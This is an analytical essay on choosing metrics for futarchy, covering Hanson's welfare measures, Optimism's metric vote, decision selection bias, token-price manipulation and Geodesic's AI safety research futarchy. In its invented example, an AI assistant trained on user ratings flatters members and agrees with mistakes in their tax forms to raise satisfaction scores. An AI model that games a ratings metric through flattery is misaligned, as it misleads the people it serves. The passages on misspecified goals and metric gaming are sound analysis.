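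If the invented community's members could sell their places, a better assistant would raise the price of a place. But the price would reflect what buyers can afford and ignore harm to people outside the community. Hanson's main reservation is that market prices discount future returns so steeply that later generations hardly count. He would therefore give a large weight to a distant goal, such as medical immortality or a million people living in space. Most voters may not share that goal, which again raises the question of who sets the weights.

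Each citizen could instead submit a formula that gives every outcome a value from 0 to 1, and officials would add up the values. Hanson expects organisations to help people write these formulas. But this method rewards exaggeration. A citizen who honestly gives outcome R a value of 0.9 and outcome P a value of 0.7 shifts the difference between their totals by 0.2 in R's favour, while one who gives P a 1 and R a 0 shifts it by 1 in P's favour.

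In Ralph Merkle's proposal, citizens each year rate only how well their own lives have gone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum of the ratings is the welfare measure. Citizens weigh everything that matters to them, so nobody has to design a formula. They can exaggerate too, and because the measure is a sum, it rises whenever the population grows, even if the newcomers are unhappy. It would also be too insensitive for judging an AI assistant, since health, work and family affect a person's year far more than the assistant does.

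The remaining method is to ask randomly chosen citizens which of two randomly chosen packages of outcomes they prefer, then fit a formula that predicts their choices. It came third in Hanson's polls, behind the legislature and market value. One advantage for the invented community is that members don't need to name weights. Someone who finds it hard to say what accuracy is worth can still choose between an assistant that scores 86 for accuracy and 82 for satisfaction and one that scores 80 and 90. If she can't decide, six points of accuracy are worth about eight points of satisfaction to her. The auditor can also use packages that match none of the current proposals, which makes it harder for members to vote for a favourite.

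### Finding a person's weights by asking for comparisons

In machine learning, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) developed a detailed version of this idea, which they call metric elicitation, in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. Their example is a doctor who uses software to diagnose cancer. She knows that missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm, but may be unable to quantify the difference.

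Suppose that she gives a weight of *w* to correctly clearing a healthy patient and 1 − *w* to correctly detecting a cancer. If the software estimates that a patient has cancer with probability *p*, raising the alarm is worth (1 − *w*)*p* on average and clearing the patient is worth *w*(1 − *p*). The software should raise the alarm when

(1 − *w*)*p* ≥ *w*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ *w*.

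The doctor's weight is therefore also the best threshold for raising the alarm. To find it, a computer shows her the results of two versions of the software with different thresholds, and she chooses the one she prefers. Four such choices cut the possible range in half, and each further round of four halves it again. Hiranandani and colleagues also prove that the method tolerates some mistaken answers.

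Four years later, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) reported the first test with real people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. Ten people chose between cancer-detection systems until the computer had narrowed each person's weight to a range of less than 0.05, which takes five rounds. The participants' weights implied that detecting a cancer mattered between 1.8 and 31 times as much as clearing a healthy patient. For six of the ten, the ratio was between 6 and 7.

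Ali and colleagues then asked each person 15 more questions. The fitted weights correctly predicted between 73 and 100 per cent of each person's answers, and at least 87 per cent for nine of the ten people. This accuracy is hard to judge without a rival method for comparison, since a simple rule such as "prefer the system that misses fewer cancers" might have done nearly as well. The participants were highly educated and aged 25 to 28, so they may have found the charts easier to read than most people would.

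The interviews are better evidence for asking people to compare systems. Every participant could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that choosing between two systems was easier than giving a number.

Metric elicitation finds one person's weights, so a community still has to combine its members' weights. With two metrics, it could take the median, which no single member can move far by exaggerating. For Ali and colleagues' participants, the median ratio is about 6.5. With three metrics, each member has two independent weights, and taking the median of each may produce a combination that hardly anyone supports.

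### Optimism's vote on 16 metrics

In 2024, the cryptocurrency network Optimism, which later ran a futarchy contest, let its voters choose the metrics for a real funding decision. Its fourth round of Retro Funding divided 10 million OP, the network's own tokens, among 230 software projects to reward past work. Each voter chose and weighted metrics from a list of 16 rather than judging the projects, and the combined ballots formed a formula that applied to every project.

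Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* describes how voters shaped the list of metrics through two surveys and a workshop before testing them on a trial ballot. Open Source Observer, which built the metrics, set out its principles in *A deeper dive on the impact metrics for Optimism Retro Funding 4* (2024). It wanted simple metrics that anyone could recalculate from public data, which left out contributions that the data did not show. For example, it could not credit some projects that carried out transactions on their users' behalf.

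Its co-founder Carl Cervone analysed the 108 ballots in *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)*. The median ballot used five metrics. Gas fees, which users pay for the computing their transactions need, received the largest weight, 19 per cent of the total. More voters chose the number of trusted users a project had brought to the network (75, compared with 60 for gas fees), but they gave it less weight.

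About a quarter of voters formed a "gas bloc" that put an average of 47 per cent of their weight on gas fees. If everyone had voted as they did, a project at the 90th percentile would have received 16 times as much as the median project. If everyone had voted like a second bloc, which favoured a flatter distribution, it would have received six times as much. In the actual result, it received nine times as much.

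In the *Retro Funding 4* thread where voters explained their ballots, one gave gas fees half the weight as an objective measure of use, and another argued that fees are harder to fake than online identities. Commenters on the draft metrics had objected that counting gas fees penalises efficient software, because a project that does the same job with less computing scores lower.

Several of the metrics overlapped. Gas fees appeared both as a plain amount and on a logarithmic scale, and the two versions together received 31 per cent of the weight. Metrics that counted "trusted users" received 44 per cent. They all counted an address as trusted if it passed at least two of five reputation checks, and only 83,000 addresses did. A fault in that definition would have affected all of these metrics, so a voter who spread her ballot over several of them may have spread her risk less than she thought.

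Some voters thought the definition excluded many real people, while others thought it still let in bots. Optimism found that the definition missed most transactions from a newer kind of account, which has no reputation because it creates a fresh address for each application.

Suppose members of the invented community add a fourth metric, the share of answers that users rate as good, and it always equals satisfaction. Four equal weights would then give satisfaction half of the total weight, and P's lead over R on the raw average would grow from 0.3 points to 2.25. Before a vote, the auditor should check how closely the candidate metrics are correlated, and either merge those that measure the same thing or have them share a single weight.

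Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* retrospective acknowledges that voters did not clearly understand the effect of the logarithmic versions. On a plain logarithmic scale, a project with 1,000 transactions earns three quarters as much as one with 10,000, but on an ordinary scale it earns a tenth as much. In the retrospective's own example, the smaller project earns half as much, which a plain logarithmic scale does not produce.

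Voters also did not always choose what they had said they wanted. In a survey before the vote, 39 per cent of respondents preferred to reward the quality of network activity and 16 per cent preferred to reward its growth. In the vote, growth metrics received 41 per cent of the weight and quality metrics received 9 per cent. Cervone notes that only 38 people answered the survey, that some may have changed their minds, and that the available quality metrics were weak. If weak metrics explain the difference, voters' preference for quality had little effect because nobody had found a good way to measure it.

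Voters in the experiment spent two hours on average, compared with 16 in the previous round, and 71 per cent of those surveyed thought that metrics gave more accurate results than reviewing projects individually. But voters could see each project's score while they voted, and some warned that this let people pick a favourite project and then choose the weights that would reward it. Optimism itself questioned whether having many voters quickly choose what they prefer provides enough analysis.

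### Panels that choose for everyone

A community can give the analysis to a smaller group. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) calls for studies in which users, specialists and regulators negotiate the metrics for an AI system. It cites a project in which child-welfare workers helped define fairness and held widely differing ethical views. Face-to-face negotiation can reveal such differences, but confident speakers may dominate, and people outside the group have no influence.

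Another approach is to let people choose metrics separately and have experts reconcile their choices. *I think this is fair* (2025) describes people who selected fairness metrics for an AI model. Most used different metrics for different features, such as a person's age, whereas AI experts commonly apply one metric to all features. Many fairness metrics are mathematically incompatible, so no model could have met all the requests. The study suggests showing people the Pareto frontier, which is the set of options that can't be improved on one metric without getting worse on another. P, Q and R are all on the invented community's frontier, but the current assistant is not, because R is at least as good on every metric. The frontier can rule out bad options, but the experts would still need to know which of the remaining options people prefer.

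A citizens' panel chosen by lot would be more representative than a group of specialists or volunteers. Its members could hear from experts and from people affected by the assistant, and spend days on the question instead of two hours. A small panel can still differ from the community by chance. If it has 50 members, the margin of error for any vote is about 14 percentage points, so a split of 28 to 22 is weak evidence of what the whole community would choose.

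The panel could therefore draft two or three complete metrics, with weights, scales and floors, and let all members vote on them. According to Open Source Observer's *S7*, Optimism moved in this direction in a later season by having citizens vote on ready-made algorithms for distributing rewards, starting with three. Voters no longer have to understand how 16 separate weights interact, but whoever writes the algorithms decides which combinations voters can choose.

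Panellists should not know the forecasts for current proposals, because they could pick weights that favour the proposal they prefer. However, Optimism found that its voters could judge a metric only after seeing how projects scored on it. Panellists could instead test their drafts on past versions of the assistant and on invented cases. If a draft gives a high rank to a version that everyone remembers as terrible, they will know something is wrong with the draft.

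### Changing the metric

Whoever chooses the metric will eventually want to change it, but traders may already hold shares based on the old one. Suppose the community votes for accuracy and adopts R, a trader pays $0.85 for a share in R, and the community then switches to satisfaction before settlement. If the auditor settled the share using the new metric, the trader would receive about $0.82 and lose money, even though her accuracy forecast was right. Traders would have to predict votes on the metric as well as the effects of proposals. Members who owned shares could also vote for whichever metric paid them most.

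Settling old shares under the old metric avoids this problem, but makes change expensive. Hanson notes in his Overcoming Bias post on welfare measures that every change adds new kinds of assets, which stay in circulation until officials have taken all the measurements they refer to. If shares last for *H* months and the metric changes every *T* months, up to

*H*/*T* + 1

versions of the metric can be in use at once. With the invented community's horizon of twelve months, an annual change means two versions and a quarterly change means five. With Hanson's horizon of twenty years, an annual change would mean 21. The auditor would have to keep every old test running, and traders would have to divide their attention and money among more markets, so prices would probably become less reliable. Hanson regards this as a reason to limit how often the metric changes.

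A metric that never changes eventually stops measuring what it was chosen to measure. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified about two years after creating it, because of faulty tests and leaked answers. A community that had committed itself to that benchmark for five years would have spent the last three rewarding the wrong things. Some updates don't require a new version of the metric, though. For example, the auditor's fresh questions already keep the accuracy test up to date without changing the rule for paying shares.

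The community could save larger changes for its regular review, perhaps once a year, so that members have time to gather evidence. But waiting also delays needed fixes. If the community makes a decision every month and discovers a serious fault in the metric two months after a yearly review, it will make ten more decisions with that metric before the next review.

An emergency veto works faster but gives its holders power over policy. A panel that disliked Q could declare any metric faulty as soon as Q seemed likely to win. Members can limit this power by letting the panel suspend new decisions but not choose a replacement metric or change the payout of existing shares. They can also require specific evidence for a suspension, such as a five-point rise in the metric while experts' grades of real conversations fall. The suspension could end after 60 days unless members vote to confirm it.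 Members should also bar panellists from trading.

Traders would lose little from such a suspension, because the exchange would refund any shares in the suspended proposals. The panel can also respond to faults that traders in Hanson's veto market missed. The community could reasonably use annual reviews for ordinary changes and keep the veto for faults that are already causing harm.

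## How the metric shapes later decisions in a futarchy

While a metric is in force, it influences which proposals people write, what traders study, which option wins, how the winning team works and who gets paid.

### From the first proposal to the last payout

Suppose the invented community votes to use satisfaction as its metric. Its members also care about privacy, which their ratings hardly reflect. One member has a plan to delete all conversations after a month. Under Hanson's suggested terms, she would pay $100,000 to submit it and receive $1 million if it passed, so she needs at least a 10 per cent chance to break even. She expects the plan to leave the ratings unchanged, which makes it unlikely to pass, so she never submits it.

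In *Questions about Futarchy*, Gelman (2005) objected that the fee would shut many people out and asked whether a futarchy would need something like primary elections to thin out thousands of competing proposals. In *Issues with futarchy*, Lizka V (2021) suggested letting people collect signatures instead of paying. That would bring the privacy plan before the traders, but they would still price it at 80 points, the same as the current assistant.

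Other plans cannot go to the markets at all. Lizka V, then an intern at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, mentions Hanson's idea of a treaty that gives another country's citizens weight in a nation's welfare measure. Traders can judge whether the treaty is good strategy, but only voters may change the measure, so neither the markets nor a vote covers the whole decision.

Once the market opens, traders pay for information that helps them predict ratings. They might survey members about the assistant's tone, but they earn nothing by finding out how often private conversations leak. They also have reason to keep their findings secret. Lizka V worries that markets could displace public sources such as polls. A community that checks its metric against experts' grades should therefore keep paying for those grades, since traders will not publish a substitute.

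The winning team can also try to influence the measurement. Lizka V expects that if a welfare measure relied on people rating their lives from 1 to 10, firms would bribe pollsters, influence who answers, or run campaigns to change what people mean by a 7. The community's team could similarly ask for ratings only after easy questions.

When the market settles, the traders who predicted the ratings best make money, so they have more to bet on the next decision. Someone who correctly predicted a privacy scandal earns nothing unless it affected the ratings. After several rounds, the traders with the most influence on prices may therefore be experts on the metric who know little about what it omits.

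### Does a futarchy magnify a bad metric?

*Futarchy and Unfriendly AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares futarchy to a powerful AI system that pursues a badly specified goal. Together with Lizka V's objections, it supports an argument with four premises:

1. Any official metric omits or misjudges some of what people value.
2. A futarchy rewards people for raising the metric, whether or not this serves the goal.
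3. The easiest ways to raise a metric are often ones that separate it from the goal.
4. Nobody has the job of rejecting a proposal simply because it is bad.

If all four are true, a faulty metric will do more damage in a futarchy than in an institution that follows it less consistently.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Lizka V adds that fixing a metric involves a trade-off, because measures that are hard to manipulate, such as life expectancy, leave out a lot, while more nuanced ones are easier to manipulate. The second premise follows from how the shares pay out, and Hanson accepts it.

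The evidence for the third premise consists mostly of examples. GDP does not change if two parents each look after their own child, but it rises if they pay each other to look after the other's child. Lizka V also imagines colleges that care only about their place in an official ranking. They would pay people to apply, build terrible gyms, and hire random people to teach one small class each. If the ranking counted graduates' earnings instead, they might close every department except engineering and computer science.

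These examples show that harmful shortcuts exist, but honest improvements can be easy too. In the invented community, better factual data raises accuracy without a shortcut. The third premise becomes more plausible as a community runs out of honest improvements and people keep looking for ways to score higher.

The fourth premise is too strong for Hanson's design, which has courts and a veto market, though these deal only with particular faults, such as a welfare definition that builds in a policy. Lizka V argues that a policy is less likely to be harmful if several very different bodies have approved it, since each might notice a problem the others missed. A futarchy gives up some of this protection in return for quicker and clearer decisions.

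One commenter on *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* replied that the current government is also "unfriendly", because parties pursue votes, which are a poor and unwritten proxy for welfare. In a futarchy, anyone can read the formula, see which decisions it produced and campaign to change it. Other commenters pointed out that a futarchy works at human speed, so people have time to correct it, and that officials could ignore a ridiculous result.

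The reply is right that an open metric makes faults easier to find, but the faults can do more damage before anyone finds them. Politicians who want votes also have to deal with courts, journalists, colleagues and their own consciences, so they pursue votes inconsistently. That inconsistency limits both the harm from a bad measure and the benefit of a good one. A futarchy should therefore do better than other institutions if its metric is very good and worse if its metric is poor. Lizka V doubts that people could agree on a good enough measure of national welfare, and prefers decision markets that merely inform voters.

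### One month or twelve

Delaying the ratings by three months was enough to make R beat P. Suppose traders expect these satisfaction scores over a longer period:

| Invented forecasts of satisfaction | After one month | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| P: train on user ratings | **90** | 78 |
| R: better factual data | 82 | **84** |

Members enjoy P's flattery at first, but over the year some learn that the assistant agreed with mistakes in their tax forms. P wins by eight points if the shares settle after one month, and R wins by six if they settle after twelve. If the two readings are averaged equally, P still wins by 84 to 83. R wins only if the later reading has more than about 57 per cent of the weight.

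A longer horizon captures more of a proposal's effects but makes trading less attractive. Lizka V notes that a trader would gladly correct a 10 per cent error in a price if the market settled in a year. Over twenty years, the same profit comes to about 0.5 per cent a year, less than a savings account might pay.

Traders can reduce this cost by staking assets that grow in the meantime, such as index funds. They can also sell their shares early, once others agree with them. Neither helps much if nobody else will see the evidence for many years.

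Paul Hewitt, whose critique Hanson discussed in *Hewitt on Futarchy*, asked whether a market on twenty or more years of national statistics could be accurate when the decision is made, not just shortly before the outcome is known. As Lizka V observes, most studies that praise prediction markets cover short periods, so they can't be used to settle this question. There is much more evidence in favour of a market on the invented community's twelve-month score.

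Even a twenty-year horizon can miss later harm. Lizka V imagines a policy that raises welfare for twenty years and ruins it for the next hundred. Hanson's final term counts later welfare as officials define it at the end of the twenty years, so it would penalise the policy only if those officials could foresee the disaster.

Bets also pay nothing if the system that settles them has collapsed. Suppose P has a 10 per cent chance of causing a scandal that closes the community within the year. If the exchange refunds every share when the community closes, traders will price P as if the scandal could not happen. The community could instead have shares pay zero when it closes, which would lower P's price by 10 per cent. No payout rule can make traders account for a catastrophe that also destroys the exchange.

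### When a decision is too small for the metric

Many useful decisions have little effect on a broad metric. For example, a new supplier of tax data might raise overall satisfaction from 80 to 81, while other factors, such as a change in tax law or a rival product, cause satisfaction to vary with a standard deviation of eight points.

The average payout is still 81 cents, so the noise does not bias the price, but it makes knowledge less valuable. A trader who knows about the extra point and buys at 80 cents will make a profit only about 55 per cent of the time. She would need about 173 such independent trades to have a 95 per cent chance of coming out ahead, which would take more than 14 years with one decision a month. She cannot cancel the noise by selling a share in the current assistant, since the exchange will refund one of the two trades.

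The community would probably reject the new supplier. Traders who quote prices for a volatile asset usually leave a wide gap between their buying and selling prices, and Hanson's rule requires the price difference to be at least twice that gap. If the gap is more than half a cent, a one-point improvement cannot pass. A community could reject ten such improvements without noticing that together they would have added ten points.

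Hanson's remedy is to use narrower metrics for smaller decisions. Open Philanthropy (2014), in notes on his proposals, describes an aid organisation that would judge a water purification project by regional mortality. According to Lizka V, Hanson also suggests using the main markets to set up smaller decision markets for local issues.

If 5 per cent of members' conversations are about tax, and the supplier would raise satisfaction in those conversations by 20 points, overall satisfaction would rise by one point. A share that pays according to satisfaction in tax conversations alone would gain 20 cents. Even if tax ratings also vary by eight points for other reasons, an informed trader would profit about 99 per cent of the time.

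A narrower metric omits more. A supplier could improve tax answers by making the assistant slower for everyone, and the tax metric would not capture the slowdown. Lizka V proposes a rule that could help, under which a policy passes if the markets predict that it will significantly raise one part of the welfare measure and no other part triggers a veto. The community could approve the supplier if tax satisfaction clearly rises and the markets do not clearly predict a fall elsewhere. Those markets would still not detect small losses.

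### Two coins

Even a perfect metric, measured on the right date, would not guarantee good decisions. Traders estimate what the metric will be if the community chooses an option, but the circumstances in which the community chooses it may affect the result as much as the option itself. Mistaking the effect of those circumstances for the effect of the option is called decision selection bias.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight compares mistaking correlation for causation in conditional bets to the same mistake in medicine. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Someone betting on a stranger's survival should therefore consider the stranger's vitamin D level even if vitamin D has no effect on survival. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*,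 a post from 2015, describes an election in which the risk of a nuclear attack is 2 in 7 whoever wins. Bets conditional on each candidate's victory still imply different risks, because other circumstances influence both the election and the attack.

Dynomight's main example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59 per cent chance that this side is heads. Traders buy conditional shares that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser flips the coin whose shares cost more.

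Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market on Manifold, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts. In his version, traders would learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Until then, anyone who bought B for less than $1 had little risk of losing money. If B always landed heads, the share would pay $1. If it always landed tails, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip A, and the buyer would get a refund. Traders did bid B far above A, even though everyone knew A was more likely to land heads.

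The final prices in Bailey's market were sound, because traders knew which coin they had by then. Dynomight therefore proposed a version with an unpredictable end. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once, and if it is 2, traders learn the truth about B. The two events are equally likely to come first. If B is trading above A, its fair price *U* satisfies

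*U* = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41*U*),

where 0.41*U* is the refund that buyers receive if they learn that B always lands tails. The solution is about 74 cents. If the market closes before anyone learns the truth, the organiser will flip B, the worse coin.

That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the same rules can cause larger mistakes. A trick coin with a 45 per cent chance of heads would trade at about 62 cents, still above coin A. A commenter on Dynomight's post objected that a buyer who pushes B's price above A's risks causing the flip herself. The formula already includes that risk, which lowers B's price from nearly $1 to 74 cents but does not eliminate the bias.

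A futarchy can adopt a proposal that loses money on average if traders may learn an important detail about it before the decision. A proposer can leave such a detail open deliberately. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an August 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a $600,000 marketing campaign that is worth $1.2 million if a large exchange joins and $100,000 if it doesn't. With a 20 per cent chance that the exchange joins, the campaign loses $280,000 on average. But it is more likely to pass if the exchange joins, so shares conditional on its passing can trade high enough for it to be adopted. According to the post, its calculation exaggerates the effect, because the campaign sometimes also passes when the exchange stays away.

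### Why a better metric does not remove the bias

The calculation for coin B would be the same if the shares paid on accuracy, satisfaction or even the community's true goal. The bias comes from the refund and from what people might learn before the decision, and neither depends on what the auditor measures.

Dynomight offers a proof that no payout rule can solve the problem if the exchange cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. Suppose two traders agree about a proposal's chance of passing the price test and about everything that would happen if it passed, but disagree about how it would perform in the cases where it fails. They therefore value the proposal differently overall. But any payout rule gives them the same expected earnings, so they will pay the same price, and the market price won't reflect what they disagree about.

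The choice of metric can still affect the size of the bias. Satisfaction depends on many circumstances that might also influence a decision, such as the community's finances. Accuracy on a fixed kind of tax question probably depends on fewer of them.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when decision-makers use information that prices don't reflect. His example is a company whose board knows exactly what the firm would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only a range of possible values. The board keeps her only when the firm is worth more with her, so the price of shares conditional on keeping her reflects only those cases. That price can make keeping her look better even when dismissing her is the better choice given what traders know. Hanson chose this example as a worst case, and he shows that the error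 is rare across other correlations between the firm's values with and without her. This frequency comes from his model and may not match how often real boards would encounter the error.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both coin examples produce badly biased prices, but says this happens only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. A futarchy can avoid this by announcing when the decision will be made and letting people with inside information trade beforehand. If nobody knows when the best moment to decide will be, it can hold a separate market at each possible time, with "wait" as an extra option. In Dynomight's second version, traders would then choose each day between flipping A, flipping B and waiting. A share in flipping B now would be worth 59 cents, since nobody could learn anything between the pricing and the flip.

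This is a good answer to the coin example. The invented community could follow it by requiring complete proposals, publishing all its data a week before the decision and measuring prices over a short, fixed period. But it could not force traders or developers to reveal everything they know by then.

### Biases that traders create themselves

Some critics argue that markets will produce the bias even without a trick coin or secretive board. Suppose satisfaction in a year will be 90 if the assistant's supplier keeps improving its model and 70 if it doesn't, and both are equally likely. Someone proposes a lavish anniversary party that would use up part of the support budget and lower satisfaction by two points in either case. Traders believe the markets approve such luxuries in 80 per cent of good times but only 20 per cent of bad times.

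| Invented expected satisfaction | Party approved | Party rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approval reveals nothing about the future | 78 | **80** |
| Approval is a sign of good times | **84** | 74 |

When traders hold this belief, the market approves the party by ten points. A trader who knows that the party does harm cannot profit by selling its shares at less than 84 cents, because satisfaction does average 84 in the cases where the party goes ahead. The critics add that informed traders benefit from such a belief. Someone with bad news about the supplier can put her money into the shares more likely to count, without tying up half of it in shares that the exchange will refund. On this view, futarchy is parasitic on the organisation it governs, because the community pays for the party and the traders keep their profits.

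The argument shows that a harmful belief can sustain itself, not that one usually will. Approval can reveal only information that some traders have and prices do not yet reflect. If everyone learned before the decision that times would be good, shares in the party would be worth 88 cents and shares in cancelling it 90, so the party would lose. Traders might instead believe that communities hold parties to distract members from bad news, which would reverse the bias. The critics are most convincing about decisions where knowledge is widely scattered and hard to share, which are also the decisions where a community most needs a market.

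### Deciding at random

Making some decisions at random can break the link between an option and the circumstances in which a community chooses it. Adopting bad policies at random would be harmful, so Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept.

This does little if the exchange treats random rejections like all the others. In the party example, it would raise the price of rejection only from 74 to about 74.6 cents. One of Hanson's readers asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the decision being random, which would work much better here. A share that paid only after a random rejection would be worth 86 cents, because random rejections cover the same mixture of good and bad times as approvals, but without the party. Comparing 86 with 84 shows the true loss of two points. But the exchange would refund these shares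 at least 95 per cent of the time, so few people might bother to trade them.

Yiling Chen and colleagues found a more complete solution, which Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, explain and adapt to ordinary trading. Every option must have some chance of selection, even if the best-priced one has by far the highest. The exchange then divides each trader's gain or loss by the selected option's chance. If an option has a chance φ, a trader expects the payout to be *m*, and the price is *p*, her average gain is

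φ × (*m* − *p*)/φ = *m* − *p*.

The chance of selection cancels out, so she earns as much from correcting the price of an unlikely option as from correcting the favourite's.

The same rule removes the bias from coin B. Suppose the organiser flips the higher-priced coin 95 per cent of the time and the other coin 5 per cent of the time. If traders learn that B always lands tails, he will still flip it one time in 20, and buyers will then lose 20 times what they paid. On average, they lose the full price, just as if he had always flipped B. B's fair price is therefore 59 cents, below A's 60.

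If the invented community chose at random, giving R a 90 per cent chance and Q and P 5 per cent each, it would lose about 0.55 points of accuracy on average compared with always choosing R. Traders would also have to deposit enough money to cover losses 20 times as large as usual. The community would have to be willing to carry out every option, so it would need to exclude dangerous proposals before trading began, for example with a safety floor.

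The method also assumes that traders care only about their profit from the trade. A developer who will receive a contract if P wins has another reason to buy shares in P, and random selection does not remove that reason.

### Token price as the metric

Some organisations that use blockchains avoid writing a metric by using the price of their own token, a digital asset traded somewhat like a company share. In this kind of futarchy, a proposal passes if traders expect the token to be worth more with it than without it. This resembles the market-value measure on Hanson's list.

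A token price requires no auditor, test questions or survey, and it changes as soon as people's expectations do, so nobody has to wait twelve months. It also reflects costs. If the organisation wastes $1 million, the token should lose value, while a community that judges proposals only by accuracy would ignore the waste unless it lowered the test score.

However, the token price reflects only what buyers will pay for. If flattery kept more people subscribed to an assistant, it could raise the token price while making members' decisions worse. General enthusiasm for cryptocurrencies can also move the token price far more than any proposal would. A trader who pays too much for an accuracy share loses money when the auditor publishes the score, but there is no equivalent score to correct an overpriced token. A performance measure is therefore better for a community whose goal is a useful assistant,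 provided the community also limits what each proposal may spend.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* explains how a proposer could steal from an organisation governed by token price. Suppose he asks it to pay his own company $1 million for useless advice. The token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes. Under the rules, the proposal passes only if the token's price conditional on passing is at least 2 per cent higher than its price conditional on failing. To get it passed, the proposer keeps buying tokens in the conditional-on-passing market at $1.02, four cents more than each is worth.

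If other traders sell him 10 million tokens, he loses $400,000 on them but receives $1 million, so he keeps $600,000. They would have to sell him 25 million tokens to wipe out his profit. If the proposal fails anyway, he gets his stake back and loses only the cost of submitting it. Many holders won't sell, because they want to keep their tokens even if the organisation wastes some money.

A commenter replied that the token would fall by much more than 2 per cent, because a successful theft shows that others can succeed too. He said he would price his own organisation's token 5 to 10 per cent lower if it approved a proposal of this kind. If the token fell by 8 per cent, the proposer would overpay by ten cents per token, and sales of 10 million tokens would cancel his profit.

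The post's author replied that many holders would keep their tokens even then, because they value the tokens well above the market price. The author also replied that the commenter's protection relies partly on decision selection bias, since traders treat approval as evidence that the organisation was already vulnerable. A futarchy that randomised its decisions to remove this bias would weaken the protection.

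The commenter's point means that small thefts are riskier than the original numbers suggest, but large ones can still be profitable. The post recommends letting outsiders bet against a proposal without first owning tokens, and having reviewers reject abusive or vague proposals before trading begins. It acknowledges that reviewers could block honest rivals and let their own proposals through.

A performance metric does not prevent this kind of manipulation either. The proposer could buy up accuracy shares in the same way, and he would overpay less if his useless advice did not lower the test score. The community can cap payments, pay proposers only after they finish the work, and bar them from trading on their own proposals.

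### When people dispute the result

Even with a precise metric, someone has to judge the outcome, and people who bet correctly lose money if that judgment is wrong. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a market on the betting site Polymarket about whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. People traded about $7 million. Someone proposed settling the market as "Yes" when no qualifying agreement existed. Others challenged the proposal, but the settlement process accepted it.

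Polymarket relies on a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose a result and back it with a deposit. If someone objects, holders of UMA's token vote on the answer. The vote can correct honest mistakes, and more than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues studied concerned proposals submitted too early. But voters can also have money on the result. When the truth is clear, shares in the wrong answer may cost two cents. Someone who bought a million of them for $20,000 and then swung the vote would receive $1 million.

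Other sites, such as Kalshi, employ their own staff to settle bets. This works for complicated questions but requires people to trust the operator. Automatic data feeds require less trust, but they suit only simple facts such as a currency's price. The invented community could automate much of its accuracy test, but it would need human judgement to decide whether an answer broke a safety rule or whether a survey was fair.

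Liu and colleagues propose letting voters settle most disputes but allowing anyone to appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can confiscate the deposits of voters who supported a wrong result. The deposits must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. In simulations that used past Polymarket and UMA data and the paper's middle assumption about the cost of checking evidence, rewards of at most $120 per dispute attracted enough voters in 99 per cent of the markets the system accepted.

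Their security calculation is based on how much people have bet, but a futarchy's decisions can be worth far more than the bets. A developer might receive a $5 million contract because traders expect it to corrupt the metric's reading a year later. Deposits that cover only the traders' gains would then be too small.

The threat of corruption matters more when the proposals are close. Suppose P's true satisfaction score after twelve months will be 78, but its developer might persuade the auditor to report 90. If traders put the chance of that at 10 per cent, P is worth 79.2 cents and loses to R, which is worth 84. P wins only if the chance exceeds 50 per cent. If R were one point above P's true score instead of six, P would win with a chance of just over 8 per cent.

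A commenter on *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI* suggested that whoever proposed a goal should decide afterwards whether the community had met it, and reject results that satisfied only the wording. This approach has the same weaknesses as choosing a metric after the fact, and a losing trader would have reason to call the judge biased. The community could at least require the judge to explain each rejection in writing.

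## What trials of futarchy show about choosing a metric

In his reply to Cowen, Hanson proposed trying decision markets on a small scale first. Three organisations did so in 2025, and each had to state in advance how it would measure success. Geodesic chose AI safety research projects, while Optimism and the Uniswap Foundation awarded grants to cryptocurrency projects.

### Upvotes, papers and citations

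Geodesic, an AI safety research startup, mentors projects in MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Research Students), a training programme in Cambridge, England. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) presented nine proposals from three groups of mentors and invited the public to bet play money on them on Manifold. In October 2025, Geodesic used the resulting forecasts to choose one project from each group.

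Geodesic saw no clear single metric for research, so it averaged the forecasts for five yes-or-no outcomes. It did not claim these were the best possible measures.

| Outcome | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Post on the forum LessWrong | 50 upvotes within a month of posting | Post within 6 months |
| Popular post, if there is a post | 150 upvotes | Within a month of posting |
| Research paper | Upload to arXiv, a public archive | Within 9 months |
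| Conference, if there is a paper | Acceptance by ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS | Within 6 months of upload |
| Citations, if there is a paper | 10 citations | Within a year of upload |

The first and third deadlines ran from 1 December 2025, when the programme began. A team that uploaded its paper on the last permitted day could therefore collect citations until September 2027.

Geodesic's list of outcomes and its notes give different conditions for the question about 150 upvotes, which could have changed prices. Under the list, the question applies if the team publishes a post, but under the notes, Geodesic would cancel it if the post failed to reach 50 upvotes. Suppose a team is sure to publish on time and has a 40 per cent chance of reaching 50 upvotes and a 10 per cent chance of reaching 150. The forecast for 150 upvotes should be 10 per cent under the list but 25 per cent under the notes, which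 count only posts that reach 50.

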